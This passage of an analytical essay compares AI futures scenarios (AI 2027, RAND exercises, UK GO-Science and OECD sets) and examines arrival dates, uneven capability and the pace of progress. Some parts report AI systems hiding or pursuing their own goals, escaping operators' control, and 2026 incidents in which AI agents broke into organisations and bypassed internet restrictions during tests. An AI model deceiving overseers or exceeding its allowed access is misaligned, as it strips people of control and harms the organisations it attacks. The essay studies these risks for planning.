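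This suited the institute's aim of countering the gloomy futures that dominate films and novels. But the entries couldn't be used to test whether a policy works, because every policy in them has to succeed. The deadline also caused trouble for at least one entrant, who said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine a World* that AGI would probably come much more slowly than in their story, and that humanity would probably survive for that reason. The entrant called it "extremely contrived" to have AGI develop that fast and still have people handle it carefully enough. If the entrant's best guess was a date after 2040, the rules excluded the future they thought most likely to go well.

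### One timeline, two endings

*AI 2027* follows a single course of events until OpenBrain's oversight committee votes on whether to slow down. The AI Futures Project wrote the "race" ending first and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from "roughly the same premises".

In the race ending, AI with goals of its own builds its successors and gives them the same goals. Governments and companies give it more and more control because it is so capable. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI. This seems to work, though the company has only a few months' lead and can't be sure. The US and China make a deal in both endings. Both countries' AI systems are secretly pursuing their own goals at the time in the race ending, but only China's are in the slowdown ending.

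Lifland told AXRP that the team thought the race ending was more likely. The team wrote the other ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

Since AI automates coding at the same time in both endings, that date can't explain why humanity survives in only one of them. The endings differ in the vote, but also in luck. In the slowdown ending, the safer method happens to work, and Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier there than it should expect to be. To separate the effect of the vote from that of luck, the team would have needed four endings, one for each combination of the company racing or slowing down and its safety methods working or failing. Readers who attribute the whole difference to the vote will overestimate what a few months' delay can do.

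The team also tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, so that success wouldn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but Lifland said they couldn't make the international politics believable. The early date probably contributed to the problem, because it left governments very little time to reach an agreement.

### Exercises that begin with AGI

Some groups use the assumption in role-playing exercises. RAND, a US research organisation, runs two-hour sessions in which 10 to 16 people, usually playing members of the president's National Security Council, respond to an AI crisis in two rounds. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. RAND also uses the assumption in written research. Its *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes a RAND report that assumes AGI has emerged and explores eight ways it could change the world order.

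Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) start their scenarios in *Infinite Potential* with a crisis because experts don't agree on what AGI is, and AGI's effects are so uncertain that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly through laws passed in advance. The government is more likely to make policy in response to particular incidents, so it can prepare by practising its responses. The level of AI differs between these RAND scenarios but stays the same each time players repeat one.

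Four groups played the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe. Players first heard of a huge cyberattack on the United States, and about a week later in the game they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. Their preferred responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and many were incompatible. The players all faced the same AI and the same attack, so their disagreement came from how they read the evidence. They concluded that the government needed a faster way to identify an attacker, which would be useful whenever such AI arrived.

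In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a US company announces that it has AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found over six runs that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Players who thought that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to skip its normal procedures. RAND had fixed the announcement but not the takeoff speed, so players who disagreed about pace now disagreed about what would happen next. To remove that disagreement, a designer would also have to tell players what the AI can do six months after the announcement.

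The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise always begins in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose this moment because it was the last point in *AI 2027* that felt close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, but they differ in whether the AI follows human intentions. China invades Taiwan in some games, and a few end in a third world war. Players starting from the same date have therefore imagined many more outcomes than the two that the team wrote up.

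### The health department's baseline

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care made a similar choice when, in GO-Science's words, it "treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". It then rewrote four of the other uncertainties as questions about health and social care:

- Access became a question of whether the health system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI widely, and whom it would depend on for them.
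- Security became a question of whether the rules could manage the risks without making the UK less competitive.
- For adoption, the department looked at how deeply the system would use AI, and whether this would build up British capability or tie the system to one supplier's platform.
- Global cooperation became a question of whether the UK would build or buy its AI, and how much say it would have over international standards.

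The department extended its three chosen scenarios further into the future. It compared their effects on patients, staff and fairness, and then tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

The baseline is a minimum level of capability, since Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share one capability score and Take-Off has a higher one. A planner can mostly ignore capability when comparing the first two, but not when comparing either of them with Take-Off.

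By choosing whole scenarios, the department also adopted GO-Science's other assumptions. It wanted to know how the UK would use advanced AI, but all three scenarios already assume heavy use. Adoption scores 5 in Transformation Economy and 4 in Take-Off, and GO-Science describes it as solid in Augmented Growth. Unless the department added it later, the set lacks a future in which excellent medical AI exists but hospitals hardly use it, perhaps because of liability rules. That future would bear directly on the department's main question.

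### What else comes with the date

A writer who assumes that AGI arrives in 2027 can keep most of the present, including its leading companies, training methods, laws and heads of government, but one who assumes 2045 has to invent almost all of these. If a 2045 scenario describes today's companies and governments, any advice that depends on them is unreliable.

Assumptions based on the present also go out of date quickly. Karnofsky's nearcast assumed a world like that of 2022. Since then, as GO-Science notes, Chinese companies have taken the lead in open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run, and the US government has moved from prioritizing safety to prioritizing growth. Both changes affect how long a company like Magma can delay, which depends on its competitors and on what its government wants. These changes happened within four years, and a scenario set in 2045 has to allow for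 19 years of change.

Knowing the year AGI will arrive may not be enough to prepare for it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two routes to AGI that call for different preparations. If rapid progress happens quietly inside AI companies, AGI arrives in a world much like ours. Preparing to automate safety research then matters a great deal, and governments might try to agree on a slowdown. If AI transforms the economy first, it is already a much bigger political issue when AGI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. Assuming "AGI in 2032" without choosing a route therefore leaves open what position governments will be in when it arrives.

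Delaying superintelligence can also change the world it arrives in. In *AI 2040*, companies keep using the AI they have during the ten-year delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s in that scenario. A policy for superintelligence in 2040 that relied on taxing wages would have few wages to tax.

A nearcast also assumes a fast takeoff, because if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's, the change must come very quickly once it starts. Karnofsky acknowledged this as one of the main ways reality would probably differ from his set-up. He didn't think it ruined the exercise, because it is easier to think through one big decision about a powerful system before a long series of smaller ones. But a fast takeoff makes that one decision look more important than it would be if the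 same company released 20 systems, each slightly stronger than the last.

### Policies that change the date

A fixed arrival date is a bigger problem when a scenario is used to judge policies whose sole purpose is to change that date. If a writer assumes that superintelligence arrives in 2030 whatever anyone does, a treaty to slow AI development has only drawbacks in that scenario. This result follows from the assumption and is not a finding about the treaty.

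In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project fixed what governments do and let the arrival date vary. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the team recommends.

People who debate the plan compare the alternatives in the same way. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's post, one participant argued that restricting the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years, with research on algorithms continuing more slowly. Another proposal aims to gain more than 25 years by stopping development. These plans differ mainly in how much time they would gain, which a scenario with a fixed arrival date cannot represent.

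Writers can avoid part of the problem by fixing an early milestone and leaving the later ones open. Magma can delay by up to two years, and players in the AI Futures Project's exercise can try to slow progress after the superhuman coder appears. Such scenarios can include policies that take effect after the milestone. To study an earlier policy, such as a limit on building data centres, the writer has to start the scenario before the milestone and let its date depend on what governments do.

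### One policy at two dates

Another remedy is to repeat the exercise with a different date. Suppose a government in October 2026 is considering a rule under which it must test any AI system that costs more than $1 billion to train, and the company must wait six months for the results. The government runs the exercise once with AGI arriving at the end of 2027 and once with it arriving at the end of 2045.

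As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI would cost $10 billion to train in 2027 and the price of computing power halves every three years. By 2045, the price would have halved six times, making computing power 64 times cheaper. The cost of training AGI then would depend on why it took so long. If researchers lacked an idea, AGI might need no more computing power than in the 2027 case and cost about $156 million. If the delay came from AGI needing 64 times as much computing power, it would still cost $10 billion.

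| | End of 2027 | End of 2045, because researchers lacked an idea | End of 2045, because AGI needed 64 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $10 billion | About $156 million | $10 billion |
| Does the rule apply? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who could build it | A few large companies | Perhaps hundreds of organisations | A few large companies |
| Time to pass the law and hire testers | 14 months | 19 years | 19 years |

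In a scenario where AGI arrives at the end of 2027, the government would probably have no time to pass a new law and would have to rely on existing powers or a voluntary agreement.

The six-month wait is a problem too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. A foreign competitor that was three months behind and didn't have to wait would be three months ahead by the time the tests finished. A government that tested the rule on Karnofsky's Magma scenario would miss this, because that scenario gives the company at least six months to spare.

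If AGI arrives in 2045 because researchers lacked an idea, the government has plenty of time, but its rule doesn't cover the system it was meant for. The government could fix this now by setting the threshold at the amount of computing power that $1 billion buys in 2027. That amount would cost about $16 million in 2045, so the rule would cover AGI in all three columns. But it would also cover many ordinary systems by then, and the government would need far more testers or a higher threshold for routine products. An exercise set only in 2027 wouldn't show this, because both versions of the rule work equally well that year.

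The rule may also delay the arrival date assumed in the exercise. If companies have to build three systems in succession to reach AGI and the rule delays each one by six months, the rule alone moves AGI's arrival from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. When the government repeats the exercise, it should let the arrival date move back and check whether the extra 18 months are enough to pass the law.

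Repeating an exercise is practical for a two-hour game like RAND's, but much less so for a story like *AI 2027*, which took more than a year to write. The version set in 2045 also rests on more guesses, though writers can make them explicit by filling in the years in between, as the Future of Life Institute's entrants had to. An option that takes less work, close to what Karnofsky planned, is to work through the near case in full and then change one assumption at a time. In the example, changing only the price of computing power would be enough to show that the threshold shouldn't be in dollars.

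## Is AI progress shown as one level or as many?

An exercise that begins with "AGI has arrived" treats capability as a single level that AI reaches all at once. Real progress has been much less even. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* explains that AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that don't match people's sense of what is difficult. The business professor Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness in 2023.

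The OECD paper's nine ratings and GO-Science's single capability score deal with this unevenness in different ways.

### The OECD's nine scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales in a separate project, which the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs reliably, and it covers all kinds of AI, so no single system needs to match the whole profile.

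Hobbs and colleagues give each of their scenarios a rating on every scale:

| Ability | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
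| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The OECD settled the starting ratings in November 2024. The Progress Stalls scenario keeps them until 2030, although it describes AI that resembles the best systems of 2025, including those that won gold at the mathematical olympiad. If AI moved up a level in problem solving during 2025, the scenario's problem-solving rating is too low. The OECD planned its first update of the ratings for early 2026.

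All four scenarios assume that the relative speeds of progress in different abilities stay roughly the same as today, so robots lag behind in each. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also expected uneven progress, with AI improving fastest at mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks, and more slowly at robotics, creativity and long-term planning.

### Eight departures from the trend

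Those relative speeds could change, so each scenario has two variants with a different profile.

| Variant | Based on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| Simple robots | Slows | Both physical abilities rise to 3 |
| Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction falls to 2; problem solving and memory fall to 3 |
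| Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3; both physical abilities fall to 2 |
| AGI | Accelerates | Both physical abilities rise to 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Both physical abilities rise to 5; everything else goes above 5 |

The first two variants each raise one rating by one level, but they would affect a hospital differently. A narrow tool could help doctors more with diagnosis, but people would still have to act on the result. Simple agents would be no better at diagnosis, but they could handle routine computer work such as booking follow-up appointments.

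Forgetful AI and digital-only AI better show what an overall score would lose. Each has nine ratings that add up to 30 out of a possible 45, compared with 33 for Progress Continues. Adding them up assumes that every level is an equal step, which the OECD doesn't claim. Forgetful AI can complete long tasks but often fails when it must retain something that wasn't in its training data, so an accountant who knows her clients' histories would still have an advantage over it. That advantage would shrink with digital-only AI, which can learn on the job reasonably well. A care worker's job would be less exposed to digital-only AI, because robots would have improved little since 2024. A government deciding whom to retrain would make different choices in these two futures, even though the totals are the same.

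### One score, with the differences in words

Beside its single capability score, GO-Science describes several kinds of work separately:

| | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with answers that are easy to check | Beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity | Beats experts by a wide margin, including in mathematics | Has a substantial advantage over people |
| Open-ended work | Acts as a competent assistant if the task is well defined | Carries out projects of a month or more under general direction | Pursues goals over any length of time |
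| Robots | Do repetitive tasks in places such as factories | Do some tasks in changing surroundings, mostly in industry | Do complex tasks in changing surroundings in many industries |

A reader who saw only a score of 1 would probably imagine something much weaker than AI that beats experts at writing software.

The three kinds of work also improve together, so none of the five scenarios combines, for example, the best software engineering with the weakest robots. A transport department could combine them by taking one row from Take-Off and another from Slow Burn, but it would have to check that the rest of the scenario still made sense.

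*AI 2027* rates the leading AI separately on several skills, including hacking, coding and robotics, in a panel beside the text. The ratings change as the story advances, so readers can see which skills pull ahead and when. By contrast, none of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires AI to do physical work.

### Drivers and office workers over five years

Hobbs and colleagues list a starting task length and a doubling time for seven kinds of work, mostly from METR's analysis of existing tests. The last column extends each trend for 60 months from October 2025, assuming that each kind of AI keeps improving at its current speed and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

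| Work | Length AI manages half the time | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Length after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 | 12 hours |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 10 | 31 hours |
| Using websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 12 | 170 hours |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 8.6 | 870 hours |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 15 | 980 hours |
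| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 20.7 | 1,700 working years |
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 24 | 100,000 working years |

The driving figure doubles three times, from 93 minutes to 744, or about 12 hours. The computer-use figure doubles 15 times, from 1.8 minutes to about 59,000, or almost six months of full-time work. The driving figure starts out 52 times longer than the computer-use figure, but by the end the computer-use figure is 79 times longer. The two lines cross in early 2028. The trends suggest that AI will replace office workers before drivers, although a planner who looked only at the 2025 figures might expect it to replace drivers long before office workers.

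The choice of scenario also matters much more for office workers. In the OECD's published figures for mid-2030, AI can use a computer for three hours in Progress Slows and more than a month in Progress Continues. For driving, the figures are ten hours and one day, and Progress Accelerates also has one day. (The "one day" for Progress Continues is about twice what the table's own numbers produce.)

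These lengths don't all mean the same thing. For driving, the length is how long the car goes before a person has to intervene. If a fleet of 1,000 cars each drove 12 hours a day, about 500 would need help every day, so the company could hardly leave them unsupervised. The figure also describes only Tesla's system, while Waymo already runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

At an 80% success rate, all the task lengths might be five to ten times shorter. The trends outside software engineering are also based on less data. If software's doubling time is four months, as METR's more recent measurements suggest, the original 76-fold gap between software and computer use stays the same.

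A profile of trends fails in the bottom two rows, because AI's success on a set of exam questions can't show that it could do a job lasting 100,000 years. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this problem by using a one-month cap.

### Will the unevenness last?

Many people expect AI's weak spots to fill in as it improves. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, argues that the unevenness may continue. Toner works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. She gives four reasons:

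- **Checking the answer.** Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve AI quickly where a computer can tell whether the answer is right, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to tell whether a business strategy was good, because the results may take years.
- **Supplying the context.** A programmer can paste code into an AI system. A colleague of Toner's manages grants using several awkward websites, some out-of-date guidance and her knowledge of whom to call, which would be very hard to paste in.
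- **Facing opponents.** Scientists using AI in their own laboratory don't have anyone trying to trick it. A military system does, and so does any system open to the public internet.
- **Working in the physical world.** Some laboratory work already suits robots, such as mixing powders and measuring the result. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand and keeps adjusting them until they work, which is much harder to automate.

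Toner thinks AI could still surpass people at most or all things in the long run and be very disruptive before then. She doesn't argue that progress will be slow, but she wants people to focus more on the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

The strongest argument on the other side is that AI could learn to do AI research, then use that ability to fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner reports this view and says its supporters may be right. Take-Off follows a similar path, triggered by automated research.

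How much automated research would improve AI at a task depends on why AI is weak at it. If developers lack a good method, an automated researcher could find one. People learn to plan events without thousands of scored examples, so AI may be able to as well. But if developers lack information about real-world outcomes, faster research helps less. An automated researcher still has to wait to find out whether a five-year business plan worked, just as Amodei's biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

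GO-Science includes some of these limits even in Take-Off. In that scenario, AI companies pay people to record their screens while they do tasks that are still difficult for AI, and automation of physical work lags behind that of cognitive work during the 2030s. In the OECD's superintelligence variant, AI exceeds people at everything except the two physical abilities, where it equals them. So AI capabilities are uneven even in these extreme scenarios, though much less so than today.

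Some weak spots disappear quickly. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven an AI's abilities are. For each test, they subtract the average human score from the AI's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across all the tests. An AI with the same result on every test would score zero, however far above or below people it was.

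In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the experts in mathematics and 0.47 above average on the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91.

This is weak evidence that AI is becoming more even in general, and Morris and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The mathematics competition has a maximum score of 15, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, so the next model could improve much more on the puzzles than on the competition. An AI with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.47. The index would therefore have fallen as AI approached full marks, even if its mathematical ability were still growing faster than its visual reasoning.

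Scenario writers could represent the disagreement with two versions of a fast future, one in which automated research closes the gaps and one in which it doesn't. The OECD set has only the first kind, because all seven non-physical abilities are at human level or above in Progress Accelerates and both its variants. A version with problem solving at 5 and social interaction and memory still at 3 would be closer to the future Toner describes. In that world, AI might design new drugs while hospitals still needed people to coordinate patients' care.

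### What a single level hides

Toner cites a chart from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* as an example of a picture that ignores how uneven AI abilities are. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. These labels suggest that AI acquires abilities in the same order as a child. But in 2024 several of the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions while struggling to count how often two lines crossed. A child would probably learn to count the crossings long before being able to answer the science questions.

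A single level can also make dangerous abilities seem further away than they are. In Open Frontier, the scenario with the lowest capability score, AI can run cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks, and systems that escape their operators' control have caused service outages. A government that planned to strengthen its cyber defences only when AGI arrived would still be waiting in 2030 in this scenario, when attacks are already frequent. It would do better to base the decision on AI's hacking ability.

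A single level also can't show the order in which AI affects jobs. In Slow Burn, software engineers, customer service staff and accountants are among the most affected. A training programme that moved displaced drivers into customer service would put them in one of the first occupations to shrink. Planners might see that risk in a profile of AI's separate abilities, but they wouldn't see it in an average.

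### What a profile costs

The OECD's set rates nine abilities in each of 12 profiles (four scenarios and eight variants). Few ministers will read all 108 ratings, and some are redundant because physical manipulation and robotic intelligence have the same rating as each other in every profile.

More categories wouldn't necessarily help. Morris and colleagues point out that too few categories can hide important strengths and weaknesses, while too many are unwieldy. Frameworks based on human psychology usually have about 10 to 20 broad abilities. Lists of practical skills are easier to relate to jobs, but one European list has about 14,000 skills.

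Abilities can also be uneven within a category, so a category rating has the same problem as a single overall score, on a smaller scale. For example, knowledge, learning and memory get a single rating of 3, although the best AI systems are excellent at storing and retrieving information but largely unable to keep learning after training.

The numbers can also look more exact than they are. There are decades of tests for language and vision, but no formal tests for much of social interaction and creativity, so the OECD relies on expert judgement there. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on another. Hobbs and colleagues describe their ratings for 2030 as hypothetical.

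Three ratings would probably be enough for most government departments: one for work with answers that are easy to check, one for open-ended work and one for physical work. GO-Science already describes all three in its text, so scoring them separately would add only two numbers to each scenario. A department with a more specific concern could add its own rating, such as hacking for a cybersecurity agency or driving for a transport ministry.

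## Does capability pace determine the other parts of a scenario?

Rating AI's abilities, whether with one number or nine, doesn't determine what happens to jobs, security or relations between countries. Scenario writers can treat the pace of progress as one of several uncertainties and combine them freely, or they can choose the pace first and work out the rest of each scenario from it. The UK government's 2023 set took the first approach, combining five uncertainties of equal standing. Its 2026 set took the second, sorting scenarios by capability before other factors.

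### Pace as one axis among several

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which presents the 2023 set, groups 27 smaller uncertainties, such as whether AI could improve itself, into five axes (capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics). Each axis has two extreme outcomes for 2030.

The team cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 by comparing outcomes two at a time, and experts chose the final five from those 13. Each of the ten outcomes can be paired with the eight on the other axes, which makes 40 pairs. Each pair appears in eight combinations, because the other three axes can still vary. The team could drop all eight whenever it judged a pair incoherent, so a few such judgements can remove most of the list.

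This procedure gave capability no special status, so similar AI could appear in very different worlds. Two of the five stories featured highly capable AI that might pursue the wrong goals, but one scored 4 for safety and the other 1. For 2026, GO-Science merged them into Take-Off, which has a security score of 1. As a result, the newer set has no story in which AI surpasses human experts and stays reliably under control.

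The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses only two axes: how quickly AI's capability and autonomy advance, and how many workers have the skills to use it.

| | Many workers ready for AI | Few workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress | Supercharged Progress: many jobs disappear, but new ones appear quickly | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
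| Incremental progress | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI work in teams, and industries change gradually | Stalled Progress: productivity gains are patchy, and a few firms and places get most of them |

The names can mislead. AI keeps improving steadily in Stalled Progress, whereas in the OECD's Progress Stalls it barely improves at all.

A matrix like this lets a reader easily see how much workers' skills matter at a given pace by comparing the two cells in a row. But it works best if its axes are independent, which GO-Science includes in its definition of an axis. Pace and readiness probably aren't independent, because schools and employers have less time to train people if AI advances exponentially. Yet the Supercharged Progress scenario depends on a radical redesign of education taking effect by 2030.

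If exponential progress and worker readiness each have a 50% chance and are independent, each cell of the matrix has a 25% chance. If exponential progress instead cuts the chance of readiness to 20%, Supercharged Progress falls to 10% and The Age of Displacement rises to 40%, but the matrix looks the same.

### Pace as the first branch

In its 2026 set, GO-Science still scores each scenario on separate axes, now six, but it groups the five scenarios under three capability trajectories. Scenarios on the same trajectory differ in the other uncertainties.

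| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier show most clearly that capability doesn't determine the rest of a scenario, because their descriptions of AI are almost identical. In Slow Burn, companies limit what AI may do on its own, defences against cyberattacks generally keep up, and only the most junior and routine jobs disappear. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, lay off junior staff and some managers, and get considerable productivity gains. Criminals and hostile states use the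 same models, and attacks generally outpace defences.

Scenarios on the middle trajectory vary even more on cooperation, with scores at both ends of the scale for the same level of AI. Cooperation scores 5 in Augmented Growth, where allies agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents, and 1 in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate and many countries depend on them.

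The OECD went further in putting capability first. According to the OECD (2025), several members of its Expert Group on AI Futures objected to an early version of the plan in March 2025. They thought a scale from a plateau to transformative advances was too narrow, because the future would also depend on AI's reliability, who controlled the leading models, how widely people used them and how governments regulated them. Others replied that scenarios needed limits to be rigorous and comparable. The group's compromise was to describe capability first and add the context in later work. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present their four trajectories as a baseline for analysing potential impacts.

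Adding the context afterwards lets a health ministry and a defence ministry start from the same description of AI, but then the context can't easily change the capability. The OECD's experts noted that a plateau would probably imply a collapse in AI investment, which would matter a great deal to a finance ministry. In Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues describe AI that stops improving while companies continue to spread and apply it, so the ministry would have to add the collapse itself.

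*AI 2027* gives pace the largest role. Most of its political and economic events are responses to what AI can do at the time. Politics affects pace mainly at one point, when OpenBrain's oversight committee votes on whether to slow down.

CFG falls between the two approaches. It built its stories from yes-or-no questions and only afterwards placed them on a map, with the speed of progress on one axis and the concentration of advanced development on the other. It describes both dimensions as imprecise and the positions as approximate, so the map is a rough guide to the set.

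### What higher capability is supposed to bring

GO-Science publishes a table for each uncertainty showing which outcomes on the other axes it expects alongside a high or low score. It expects higher capability to come with less access, because only companies with vast computing power and data can build the best systems, and less security, because safety measures tend to lag behind. It also expects less cooperation, because countries race each other. It expects adoption and job displacement to rise, because people use better systems more and those systems can replace more workers.

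These expectations can be compared with the scores GO-Science gave its scenarios. The figures below are the average scores for the two scenarios in each lower trajectory, and the scores for Take-Off.

| | Expected change as capability rises | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Falls | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Security | Falls | 3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Cooperation | Falls | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
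| Adoption | Rises | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | Rises | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Only job displacement moves in the expected direction at each step. Security and cooperation are highest in the middle trajectory and collapse in Take-Off. Five scenarios can't prove or disprove a general pattern, especially since GO-Science chose them for their variety. But Augmented Growth, the most secure scenario in the set, doesn't fit the tables' pattern of faster progress bringing less security.

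The expectations also conflict. Higher capability is expected to increase adoption directly, but also to reduce security. Lower security should in turn reduce adoption, because businesses trust systems they consider secure. GO-Science does not say which effect is larger. In Take-Off the direct effect is larger. Adoption scores 4 even though security scores 1, because the AI hides its goals and the arms race leads people to dismiss warnings.

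GO-Science changed its expectation about less capable AI between editions without giving much new reasoning. In 2023, it reported that experts found both lower and higher capability most coherent with less safety. Less capable AI could still do harm if there were many different systems that authorities found hard to regulate. In 2026, GO-Science makes the same argument about regulation but puts it under "higher security". The argument fits less safety better, and so does the Open Frontier scenario, which combines the lowest capability score with a security score of 2.

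GO-Science also warns that "it is possible that higher capability coexists with lower adoption", which could mean fewer job losses too. None of the five scenarios has this combination; the lowest adoption score outside Trajectory 1 is 4.

Most of the explanations that involve capability describe its effects on something else. An exception is in the cooperation table, where GO-Science suggests that low cooperation could set off races that speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. No entry describes a serious accident, public opposition or a loss of investment slowing AI down, though some of the stories include influences of this kind, such as the conflict that cuts the supply of chips in Open Frontier.

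### What changes the pace

Investment has the most direct influence on pace. If AI progress stalls, investors may withdraw, companies may buy fewer chips, and progress may slow further. A slowdown could also start because each new system takes longer to develop, as estimates cited by GO-Science suggest is possible. That would delay returns and might deter investors from funding the next system. In both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, reduced investment also constrains safety research. A slowdown could therefore leave AI less safe, although the tables link lower capability with higher security.

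However, AI spending and capability needn't move together. In Supercharged Progress, the World Economic Forum's fastest scenario, AI investment passes $1.3 trillion over 2025–2030. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, which would bring their two-year total to about $1.1 trillion. Not all of that is for AI. Even so, AI spending could pass $1.3 trillion years before 2030, whether or not the rest of the scenario comes true.

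In 2026, incidents involving AI agents led companies to pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

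In September, OpenAI went further and promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) gave a different trigger for the pause, but also reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards.

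The summer pauses were too short to move progress from one scenario branch to another. Even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, the time horizon would be only about 4% shorter than it would otherwise have been with a seven-month doubling time, and 8% shorter with a four-month one. The OECD's Progress Slows and Progress Continues branches differ by about 3.4 doublings in mid-2030. With a seven-month doubling time, all progress would have to stop for about two years to create that gap. An open-ended pause could eventually create it, but only if other companies stopped as well.

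Governments and company leaders are now arguing about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, prominent researchers and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the industry didn't pause. The same year, GO-Science listed the pace of change among the trade-offs facing policymakers. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need many more participants.

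The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that the US president had promised never to "stifle" AI. A writer starting a scenario in October 2026 could reasonably have governments either slow AI down or speed it up.

### If the pace is partly a choice

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. The team chose the condition because it thought a forecast of what is feasible would be more informative than a guess at how much anyone would choose to slow down.

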